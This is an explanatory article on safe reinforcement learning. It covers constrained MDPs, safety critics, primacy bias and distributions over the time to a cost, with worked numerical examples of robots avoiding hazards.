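# Safety in reinforcement learning as a distribution over the time to a cost

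## Costs, constraints and overcautious learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its errors matter much more when it steers a car or a robot arm than when it plays a simulated game. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must avoid certain outcomes, such as collisions and falls, preferably even while they are still learning.

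Part of that problem is how to describe danger to the agent. A single number, such as the chance of failure from the present situation, can convey it, but a probability distribution over the number of steps left before something goes wrong carries more information. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict such a distribution and give it to the agent as extra input, a method called SRPL. They were concerned that an agent punished too much early on can become too cautious to learn its task.

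### A robot in a room with hazards

In one example from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring how safely agents learn, a small robot has to cross a room to a marked goal and should stay out of circular zones on the floor. The robot can drive over these zones, and the shortest way to the goal may go through them.

The **state** is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position, its speed and the distances its sensors report. An **action** is one command to turn or drive. The **policy**, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network. After every action the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the **reward**. In this room, the robot gets a bonus for moving closer to the goal and another for reaching it. One attempt is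 an **episode**, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a **trajectory**. This setup is called a **Markov decision process**, "Markov" because the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

Later rewards usually count for less. The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away gets the weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. The **value function** is the discounted total that the agent can expect from a state s if it follows π from there on:

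$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The action-value, or Q-value, is the same expectation given both a state and a first action. A good policy picks actions that lead to high values, so a mistaken value estimate causes mistaken behaviour.

### Costs and limits

Nothing so far keeps the robot out of the hazard zones. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every step inside one, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The range between the two can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated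 four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe region. The robot ran up massive costs with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

The usual alternative keeps reward and danger in separate accounts. A **constrained Markov decision process** (CMDP) adds a cost function C and a limit β. In the version that Mani and colleagues use, C is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else, and an acceptable policy is one whose expected discounted cost stays within the limit:

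$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, C(s_t)\right] \le \beta$$

Here H is the length of the episode. The agent looks for the policy with the most reward among those that satisfy the inequality. This formulation is still standard. *CSPO* (2026), which introduces a new algorithm for safe learning, starts from the same definition and allows several costs, each with its own limit.

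Ray and colleagues drop the discount when they measure cost, so a limit of 10 allows an average of ten steps in hazard zones per episode. A robot that spends ten steps in a zone in every episode meets this limit, but so does one that spends none in nine episodes and a hundred in the tenth. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes that the main constrained algorithms all constrain an expectation. Stricter formulations bound the probability of a violation or the cost in each state, but most experiments on SRPL use the expected total.

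Costs also differ in whether they end the episode. The robot that clips a hazard zone can clip another one ten steps later, so its costs add up over an episode. When a walking robot falls, the episode ends, so its total cost can never exceed 1. Its expected cost, ignoring discounting, is then the probability of a fall, and a sensible limit has to be below 1. Mani and colleagues set the limit at 10 for two Safety Gym tasks with recurring costs, and at 0.1 for tasks in which a dropped object or a fall ends the attempt, which allows roughly one failure in ten episodes. They would probably have preferred a limit of 0 there, but it produced agents that hardly ever failed and learned nothing about the task. A fall also cuts off any future reward, so even an agent that ignores costs has some reason to stay upright, but it has no such reason to avoid a hazard zone that does not end the episode.

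### Violations during training and afterwards

An agent that knows nothing about the room will drive through hazards before it learns to avoid them. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy and the values, typically cannot guarantee that every policy tried during training stays within the limit. Researchers therefore judge a method by its violations during training as well as those of the finished policy. Thousands of collisions on the way to a safe policy are acceptable in a simulator but would not be on a street.

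Ray and colleagues evaluate the finished policy by its average reward and average cost per episode. They propose evaluating the training run by its cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of steps taken. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 10 per episode, the average training episode meets the limit when the cost rate is at most 0.01. They concede that a run whose costs swing widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low cost rate despite very high costs at the start.

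Two families of algorithm recur in the experiments. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, updates the policy by choosing the one with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost under the limit. *Lagrangian methods* multiply the cost by an adjustable weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

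A Lagrangian method is only guaranteed to produce a policy within the limit once it has converged, whereas CPO is designed to stay within the limit at every update. CPO kept closer to the limit in its inventors' experiments, but Ray and colleagues found the reverse on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. They scaled the results so that PPO, an algorithm with no constraint, scored 1 on both reward and violations. CPO scored 0.78 on reward and 0.59 on violations. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, the algorithm that CPO extends, reduced violations to 0.02, but its reward fell to 0.33. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since going round a hazard takes longer than driving through it, but we can't tell from the averages how much of the rest is due to excess caution.

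*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the opposite problem with these methods, in which agents are not cautious enough and break their limits during training because their learned estimates of future cost are too low.

### Learning from old experience

CPO is an **on-policy** method. It runs the current policy, updates it using the resulting trajectories, and then collects new ones. **Off-policy** methods also learn from data from other policies, usually earlier versions of the agent. They keep past experience in a **replay buffer** and train on random batches from it. Examples include the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network and mostly takes the action with the highest one, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside its value networks. Reusing data is attractive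 for safety because collecting new experience may cause a collision.

A replay buffer that fills gradually oversamples old experience. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, keeps every record, and trains on one random batch after each step. The record of step t is one of only a few at first and stays in the buffer until the end, so each place in the batch draws it about ln(1,000,000/t) times over the run. That is 6.9 times for step 1,000 and 0.7 times for step 500,000, so a record from the barely trained early policy is used about ten times as often as one from halfway through. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this oversampling as the reason networks overfit to early experience.

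In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) gave the name **primacy bias** to an agent's tendency to fit its first experiences too closely, which impairs its later learning. They let a SAC agent collect only 100 data points on a simulated running task, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps. In another experiment, they took an agent that was failing because it trained too often on each piece of data, and gave its replay buffer to a fresh copy. The copy learned quickly. This showed that the data were good enough and that the old networks had been unable to learn from them. The researchers therefore proposed periodically reinitializing some or all of the network's layers while keeping the buffer. Across a set of simulated control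 tasks, this raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656.

The explanation is disputed. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the heavy early training on another task and found that agents could recover, but very slowly. They also found that Q-values had grown extremely large even on the training data, which is odd for overfitting because an overfitted network should be accurate on that data. When they normalized the features inside the value network, the Q-values stopped inflating and the agent began learning immediately. More recent evidence partly supports both accounts. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with added noise and found that networks lose their ability to fit new targets mostly early in training. Resets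 helped on the two harder tasks, but in the hardest noisy settings, runaway value estimates did more harm than the gradual loss of that ability.

### Too cautious to learn

Penalties add another way for early experience to harm learning. When an untrained robot enters a hazard zone and is penalized, its value network lowers the estimate for that spot and, because networks generalize, for similar spots nearby. The robot then avoids the whole area, so it gathers no evidence that a safe path runs between two zones, and the low estimates are never corrected. According to Mani and colleagues, heavy early penalties narrow an agent's data in this way and leave it stuck with a safe but useless policy.

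Calling this primacy bias stretches the term somewhat. In the experiments of Nikishin and colleagues, the data were fine and the problem lay in the network, whereas here the data become poor. Hussing and colleagues also found inflated values, whereas low values would keep a robot in its corner. The two problems may well occur together, but fixing one might not fix the other.

In one of two demonstrations, Mani and colleagues used CPO to train a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a pen to a target orientation without dropping it. They repeated the training with lower and lower cost limits. As the limit fell, drops became rarer and the policy became more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, or about one drop in a hundred attempts, the hand learned nothing about the task and stayed still.

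The result is a clear case of overcaution, but it is harder to tell whether early experience caused it, because the experiment varied the limit and not the timing of the penalties. CPO also has no replay buffer from which to oversample old data. The algorithm itself could be the cause. When CPO finds no nearby policy that meets the limit, it ignores reward and updates the policy only to reduce cost. An untrained hand presumably drops the pen far more often than once in a hundred attempts, so much of its early training may have consisted of such updates, and holding still is a good way to reduce cost. A run that began with a loose limit and tightened it later would help to separate these explanations.

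In the other demonstration, Mani and colleagues tested the standard remedy by comparing an ordinary DQN agent with one whose network they reset during training. The resets led to significantly more failures and no significant improvement in performance. The extra failures make sense because a reset erases what the network has learned about where not to go, and the agent has to act while it relearns this. The lack of improvement would fit the idea that overcaution leads to poor training data, since a fresh network gains little from a buffer that contains hardly any successful crossings.

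Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, had already found much the same thing on three Safety Gym tasks. They added plain resets to an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, which improved the reward slightly but sharply increased the cost during training. They then trained two agents together, reset them in turn, and used the value estimates of the less recently reset agent to choose between their proposed actions. This considerably reduced the training cost and earned more reward than plain resets did. Resets can therefore work in dangerous settings, but they need a second agent that has kept what it learned about the hazards.

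Mani and colleagues change the network's input rather than its memory. The robot's sensors detect where the hazard zones are, but not how soon the robot will enter one, given its position and how it tends to move. The agent has to learn this from scattered penalties while the same penalties are already shaping its policy. A designer could make this easier by adding a description of the danger to the state. A safety critic, a learned function that scores a state or an action for risk, would supply a single number, but the agent may also need an estimate of when the danger is likely to arrive.

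## What a single safety number leaves out

A safety critic sums up danger in one number, but researchers have used several different numbers. To compare them, let T be the number of steps from the current state s to the next cost under a fixed policy, with T infinite if no cost ever occurs. Let p_k be the probability that T equals k, so p_3 = 0.1 means a 10% chance that the next cost occurs exactly three steps from now.

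### Four measures of risk

The most direct measure is the probability of a cost within K steps:

$$F_K(s) = P(T \le K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

The probability of a cost within the next K steps is easy to interpret, but someone has to choose K, and a cost at the next step counts the same as one at step K.

The expected discounted cost, which a CMDP keeps under a limit, needs no such window. For a state s, it is the value function V_C(s), with costs in place of rewards, and it includes every later cost as well as the next one.

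Another option is to count only the first cost and discount it by its distance:

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k p_k$$

This expected discount at the first cost, D(s), is the probability that the agent would incur a cost if every step also carried a 1 − γ chance of ending the episode harmlessly first. When a cost ends the episode, D(s) equals V_C(s) in any state that is still safe.

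The mean time to failure is the average of T itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\, p_k$$

The formula holds only if failure is certain to come eventually. If there is any chance that it never comes, the mean is infinite, so in practice a designer has to cap T at some horizon. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, faced a related difficulty when training a safety controller for a simulated drone and a balancing pole. They considered scoring each state by how many steps the controller would need to return to a safe region. That number jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible. A neural network computes a continuous function and tends to smooth out the jump, which makes unrecoverable states look safe. They therefore added a second estimate, based on how close the system comes to failure.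 An uncapped mean time to failure has a similar jump at the safe end of the scale.

### Warnings within a fixed window

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) presents the fear model, an early method based on F_K. The paper addresses forgetting in DQN agents. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops experiencing it, so the catastrophe becomes rare in the training data, and the network eventually makes the same mistake again.

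Their remedy is a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within k moves. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on batches drawn half from each, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is feasible because catastrophes are infrequent. The output F(s′) for the next state, multiplied by a weight λ, then lowers the target for the DQN's Q-value:

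$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Because of the half-and-half batches, a designer could not read the network's output as the probability of a catastrophe within k moves. Suppose 1% of all visited states lie within k moves of a catastrophe. A state with a 1% risk would then appear equally often in both halves of the batches, so the network would learn to output 0.5 for it. This does little harm in a penalty, since λ sets the scale anyway.

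The length of the window mattered. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short window. In some runs the agent survived for millions of steps, and in others it kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. In the better runs it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspected that the agent learned more from warnings that distinguished mild danger from certain danger. They settled on a window of 20 moves. They based their explanation on the output of individual runs, so it is only weak evidence that graded warnings help, and the graded warning was still a single number.

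### Screening actions with a discounted score

Two methods from 2020 replaced the window with discounting and scored each action separately. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic to satisfy the equation

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s', a')\right]$$

where I(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure at the next step contributes γ, one at the step after that contributes γ², and so on, so the critic learns the expected discount at the first cost. Srinivasan and colleagues call this a failure probability, but the two are equal only if γ is 1 or the failure has already happened.

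The critic first trains on an easier task, where failures are tolerable. On the harder task, the agent draws several candidate actions and discards those the critic scores above a threshold ε. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. A simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time with this filter and about three times as often under ordinary SAC. In another task, the agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits with a narrow bridge between them. It went the long way round at ε = 0.05 and straight between the pits at ε = 0.2.

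The threshold controls how much risk the agent takes, but what a given threshold permits depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure 29 steps later scores 0.047 and passes a filter set at 0.05. The filter will reject further steps toward the failure as it gets closer, but this prevents the failure only if the agent can still escape by then.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the score deliberately pessimistic. An extra term in the critic's training raises the scores of actions that the current policy would take and lowers the scores of actions already in the replay buffer, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous. The agent redraws its action up to 100 times to find one with a low enough score. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures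 by up to half compared with earlier methods. One drawback is that a high score doesn't distinguish a dangerous action from one the critic has little data on.

Srinivasan and colleagues had to keep their critic from being too pessimistic. If it learns from everything the agent has ever done, it can overestimate the risk of a cautious action from early in training because the untrained policy acted recklessly straight afterwards. They therefore train the critic on a small buffer of recent trajectories, collected with the filter switched on. Any estimate of T depends on what the agent does next, so a distribution over T can pick up the same error from old data.

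### Three states that one number can confuse

Suppose that in state A, a cost comes at the next step with probability 0.2, and otherwise never. In state B, a cost comes at step 10 with probability 0.2, and in state C it comes at step 10 with probability 0.516. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the mean time to failure capped at 100 steps, they score as follows:

| State | Cost within 5 steps | Cost within 10 steps | Expected discount at first cost | Capped mean time to failure |
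|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 80.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 82.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.516 | 0.18 | 53.6 |

The ten-step probability is the same for A and B, although a robot has one action left before the possible collision in A and ten in B. Discounting gives A and B different scores, but it gives A and C the same score, since 0.9 × 0.2 and 0.9^10 × 0.516 both come to 0.18, even though C is more than twice as likely to end in a collision. The five-step probability is different for A but the same for B and C. The capped mean is different for all three, but only slightly different for A and B, because the 80% of cases without any cost contribute most of the average.

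These differences could affect what the robot should do. In A it should probably brake or turn at once, whereas in C it can drive on for a few steps and look for a way round. The robot can't tell from a score of 0.18 which situation it is in.

The ten-step probability and the discounted score together distinguish A, B and C, so the example doesn't prove that an agent needs a whole distribution. The probabilities F_K for every K contain the same information as the distribution, because subtracting F_(k−1) from F_k gives p_k, so the practical question is how many numbers are worth learning.

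### What a distribution can and cannot express

Mani and colleagues argue that a good description of safety has to cover both the immediate chance of failure and the risk in later states. It should also reflect the risks of exploring from the present state, the randomness of the environment and the different actions the policy may choose later. They think a scalar like those used in the 2020 critics cannot express all of this, so they chose a distribution.

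They are right about immediate and later risk, as A and C show, but the argument is weaker for randomness and choice. Suppose a robot is in a gusty spot where the wind has a one in five chance of blowing it into a hazard, whatever it does. In a second case, the robot is at a calm junction with five exits, one of which leads straight into a hazard, and its policy picks an exit at random. Both states have p_1 = 0.2, and if nothing else can go wrong, their distributions are identical. However, the robot can avoid the hazard only in the second case, by choosing a different exit.

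A distribution over T, like a scalar, averages over both the environment's randomness and the policy's choice of action. The 2020 critics do better here because they score each action. At the junction, they would give one exit a high score and the other four a score of zero, while in the wind they would give every action the same score. The network of Mani and colleagues takes only the state as input, so the policy has to learn on its own which action carries the risk.

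### When the expected cost is enough

A more basic objection is that if the policy is fixed and the only safety requirement is a limit on expected cost, then expected cost is enough to check that requirement. The timing of the costs matters only through the discount.

The same goes for improving the policy. A Lagrangian method favors actions with a high value of Q_R(s,a) − λQ_C(s,a), where Q_R and Q_C are the Q-values for reward and cost and λ is the weight on cost. If both estimates are accurate, this calculation doesn't need the distribution of T. Expected costs are also convenient to learn. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) points out that a constraint on the expectation lets the safety critic use the ordinary Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

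In a Markov decision process, the state and the policy together determine the whole distribution of T, the time to a cost. A policy network could therefore in principle compute any safety description from the state, without receiving it as an input, whether the description is a single number or a distribution.

So the case for a distribution needs another basis, which may be that it makes learning easier, especially early in training, when Q_C is still inaccurate. We can't tell from theory whether a distribution helps more than a scalar, but Mani and colleagues found in one comparison that a distribution improved CPO and a scalar did not.

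The probabilities p_k may also transfer to a new problem, because a designer can use them to recalculate the first-cost measures for any discount or window. A discounted score applies only to the discount that produced it. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, A's score rises from 0.18 to 0.198 and C's from 0.18 to 0.467, which nobody could have calculated from the original scores alone. However, the p_k depend on the policy, so they can be wrong for a new task that calls for different behaviour. When costs recur, the time to the next one is also not enough to calculate the expected total.

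The requirement may also concern timing. If a vehicle needs five steps to stop, its designer might require F_5 to stay below 0.001. State A violates this limit and state C meets it, although they have the same discounted score. Finally, the designer may care more about the worst episodes than the average, which has led to separate work on distributions over total cost.

### Distributions over total cost

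A policy can meet a cost limit on average and still exceed it in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão et al., 2021) gives an example with two-step episodes. At each step the agent can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, which brings neither. If the limit is 1.95 per episode, a policy that moves with 90% probability at each step is within it, with an expected cost of 1.8. But in 81% of episodes the agent moves twice, and the cost of 2 exceeds the limit.

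Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, instead limits the **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Its safety critic estimates both the mean and the variance of the total discounted cost from each state and action. If this total follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

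where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the worst 10% of outcomes, this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations.

Unlike the mean, the formula can distinguish A from C. If a cost ends the episode, A has a standard deviation of 0.36 and an estimated CVaR of 0.81, while C has a standard deviation of 0.17 and an estimated CVaR of 0.49. But the normal approximation is poor for such rare, single costs. The exact CVaR is 0.90 for A and 0.35 for C, and the estimate for C is impossible because one cost at step 10 cannot contribute more than 0.9^10, or 0.35. The approximation is more plausible when many small costs add up. CVaR is also a single number and misses some differences. Its exact value is the same for B and C, because in both states every outcome in the worst tenth is a cost at step 10.

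Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. One version uses quantile regression, which avoids assuming a particular shape for the cost distribution. A quantile critic outputs a series of cost levels, such as the level that the total cost stays below in 90% of cases. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual training loss, which weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% level, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the estimate up to the level that 90% of total costs fall below.

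This is now a common design in safe reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) says it learns the tails because costs are rare, and it drops the lowest cost quantiles to keep its estimates cautious. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) combine a quantile critic with a penalty weight that responds to the worst recent episodes. They report the lowest cost on 7 of 10 benchmark tasks. But in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note that the tables behind this result give average costs per episode, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were.

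Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst episodes directly. They ran policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on three navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On the easiest task, CPO earned little reward and had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

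Learning the distribution of total cost did not solve the problem. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a critic with 32 quantiles on the same kind of task and penalized its predicted tail, the reward fell to almost nothing while the worst tenth remained far over budget. They had more success on running tasks with a speed limit, but there some methods with an ordinary mean-cost critic also controlled the tail, including Lagrangian methods trained with a lower budget. Success seemed to depend on whether the agent could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding. The same may well be true of distributions over time, since a better forecast of a collision helps little if every good route runs through the hazards.

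The distribution of T and the distribution of total cost also leave out different things. If two robots will certainly enter a hazard zone in three steps, but one will spend a single step inside and the other fifty, they have the same distribution of T even though their total costs are 1 and 50. If two robots will each spend ten steps in a zone, but one will start immediately and the other after 500 steps, their undiscounted totals are identical, and only the distribution of T shows which one enters first. A discounted total reflects some of the timing but mixes it with the amount. With γ = 0.9, a single cost at step 1 contributes 0.90, nearly the same as the 0.94 contributed by costs at steps 10, 11 and 12 together.

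If the first cost ends the episode, this ambiguity disappears. The discounted total is then γ^T, which has a different value for every T, so a perfect quantile critic would determine the full distribution over T. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a similar correspondence to judge, from quantiles of a discounted reward, how long their safety controller would need to reach safety. A normal approximation would lose most of this detail about timing. Removing the discount would lose all of it, because every failure would then count as 1 no matter when it happened.

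## The distribution of steps to the next cost

The probabilities p_k of the different values of T, the number of steps to the next cost, vary with the starting state s and the policy π, so they need a fuller notation:

$$f_k(s) = P_\pi(T = k \mid s_0 = s), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

A cost in s itself does not count. A robot that is already inside a hazard zone therefore has T = 1 if it is still inside after its next action. Some researchers instead set T to 0 whenever the robot is already inside a zone, which records that it is there now but not when the next cost will come.

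### Survival and hazard

People have studied waiting times of this kind for centuries, mostly to predict deaths, and the field still goes by the name of survival analysis. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, gives two other standard ways to write the same distribution. The **survival function** is the probability that no cost has come by step k:

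$$S_k(s) = P_\pi(T > k \mid s_0 = s) = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(s), \qquad S_0(s) = 1$$

The **hazard** is the probability that the cost comes at step k, given that it has not come before:

$$h_k(s) = \frac{f_k(s)}{S_{k-1}(s)}$$

Any one of the three gives the other two:

$$f_k = S_{k-1} - S_k = h_k S_{k-1}, \qquad S_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - h_j)$$

The probability of getting past step k without a cost is a product because the robot must avoid a cost at every step up to k. If the hazard is 0.1 at each step, the probability of getting past three steps is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the probabilities that the first cost comes at step 1, 2 or 3 are f_1 = 0.1, f_2 = 0.09 and f_3 = 0.081. The f_k shrink even though the hazard is constant, because the robot is less likely to reach later steps without a cost.

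### The recursion

If the transition probabilities of the environment are available, the whole distribution follows from them one step at a time. Write P_π(s′|s) for the probability that one step under π leads from s to s′. Then

$$f_1(s) = \sum_{s' \text{ unsafe}} P_\pi(s' \mid s), \qquad f_k(s) = \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, f_{k-1}(s') \quad (k \ge 2)$$

The chance of a cost at the next step is the chance that the next state s′ is unsafe. For the first cost to come at a later step k, s′ has to be safe and the first cost after s′ has to come exactly k − 1 steps later. By the Markov property, the probability of that timing depends only on s′, so it is f_(k−1)(s′). The sum over next states has to skip unsafe ones. Otherwise a robot that enters an unsafe zone and stays there for two steps would add to f_2, although its first cost came at step 1.

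*Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis* (Maystre and Russo, 2022) builds learning algorithms on this relation between consecutive states, an idea taken from reinforcement learning, where the Bellman equation links values in the same way. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (Vargas Vieyra and Frossard, 2024) writes the relation as a plain average over all next states. This is equivalent in its setting because the sequences end at the event, so no later event can enter the average. *Multi-state model with temporal-consistent survival analysis for homogeneous Markov chains* (Escobar-Bach, Popier and Sahin, 2026) allows a set of terminal states, which is closer to a room with several hazard zones.

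The survival function follows the same kind of recursion, with S_k(s) equal to the average of S_(k−1) over safe next states. Hazards need a weighted average, in which a next state counts for less if few robots survive from it, because the hazard at step k concerns only the robots still going at that point.

### A corridor with four cells

In one example, a robot moves along a corridor of cells 0, 1, 2 and 3, where cell 0 is unsafe. At each step it moves one cell toward cell 0 with probability 0.25 and one cell away otherwise. In cell 3, the end of the corridor, it stays put instead of moving away.

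Only cell 1 is next to cell 0, so f_1 is 0.25 in cell 1 and 0 in the other two cells. A robot in cell 2 has its first cost at step 2 if it moves to cell 1 and then to cell 0, which has probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A robot in cell 1 cannot have its first cost at step 2, because its only safe move is to cell 2, which is two steps from cell 0.

The values at step 3 follow from f_2(2) = 0.0625. A robot in cell 1 moves to cell 2 with probability 0.75, so f_3(1) = 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.0469. A robot in cell 3 moves there with probability 0.25, so f_3(3) = 0.25 × 0.0625 = 0.0156. The value of f_3(2) is 0 because f_2 is 0 in both neighbouring cells. At step 4, a robot in cell 2 can move first to cell 1, with probability 0.25, or to cell 3, with probability 0.75, so f_4(2) = 0.25 × 0.0469 + 0.75 × 0.0156 = 0.0234. A robot in cell 3 must stay there on its first step, because f_3(2) is 0, so f_4(3)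 = 0.75 × 0.0156 = 0.0117.

| Start | f_1 | f_2 | f_3 | f_4 | Cost within four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0469 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0234 | 0.086 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0117 | 0.027 |

From cell 1, the hazards at the four steps are 0.25, 0, 0.0625 and 0. The hazard at step 3 is larger than f_3 because it excludes the quarter of robots that entered cell 0 at step 1. It equals f_2(2) because every robot that survives the first step from cell 1 is in cell 2.

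### The scalars as summaries

The previous section wrote the three first-cost measures as sums over this distribution. Two of them are simpler in terms of the survival function:

$$F_K = 1 - S_K, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} S_k$$

The formula for the mean is the discrete version of one that Chen gives, in which the mean survival time is the area under the survival curve. Each step that the robot begins without having had a cost adds 1 to T, and S_k is the chance that it begins step k + 1 without having had one. Stopping the sum at k = M − 1 gives the mean when T is capped at M steps.

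In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the summaries are:

| Start | Cost within four steps | Expected discount at first cost | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.297 | 0.315 | 52 |
| Cell 2 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 68 |
| Cell 3 | 0.027 | 0.092 | 72 |

The mean is a poor measure of immediate risk here. A robot in cell 1 has a one in four chance of incurring a cost at its next step, but its mean time to failure is 52 steps because the robots that escape an early cost tend to wander near cell 3 for a long time. The probability of ever incurring a cost is even less useful, since it is 1 in all three cells.

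More recent scalars fit the same pattern. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, train robots to reach goals without falling or colliding, and they use a quantity that they call survival mass. It is the probability that the robot has not yet failed at a randomly chosen future step, where nearer steps are more likely choices. Written out, it is a weighted sum of the survival function:

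$$Z = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1} S_k = 1 - \frac{D}{\gamma}$$

Here D is the expected discount at the first cost, so Z contains the same information as the discounted score of Srinivasan and colleagues, with the scale reversed. *Arrive and Survive* uses the same sum but starts from a state and an action rather than a state alone.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a lemma that gives a lower bound on a policy's expected time to failure. In terms of the discounted score D, the bound is log D / log γ. For cell 1, it is 11 steps with γ = 0.9 and 37 steps with γ = 0.99, while the true mean is 52. The bound holds if D is accurate, but with heavy discounting it is far below the true mean.

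### The same cell under different policies

All the values so far depend on the 0.25 chance of moving toward cell 0. If the robot itself picks its direction at random, this number belongs to its policy, and a different policy gives different risks of a cost within four steps:

| Chance of moving toward cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.297 | 0.086 | 0.027 |
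| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.527 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 3 under the 0.75 policy is more dangerous than cell 1 under the 0.25 policy. The distribution of T in cell 1 is undefined without a policy for how the robot will behave afterwards.

Whether T can be infinite depends on the policy. Escobar-Bach and colleagues divide a chain's states into those from which it can still reach the terminal set and those from which it never will. In medicine, a patient in the second kind of state counts as cured. In the corridor, a robot with any fixed, nonzero chance of moving toward cell 0 will eventually reach it from every safe cell. If that chance is zero, the robot never reaches cell 0 from any safe cell.

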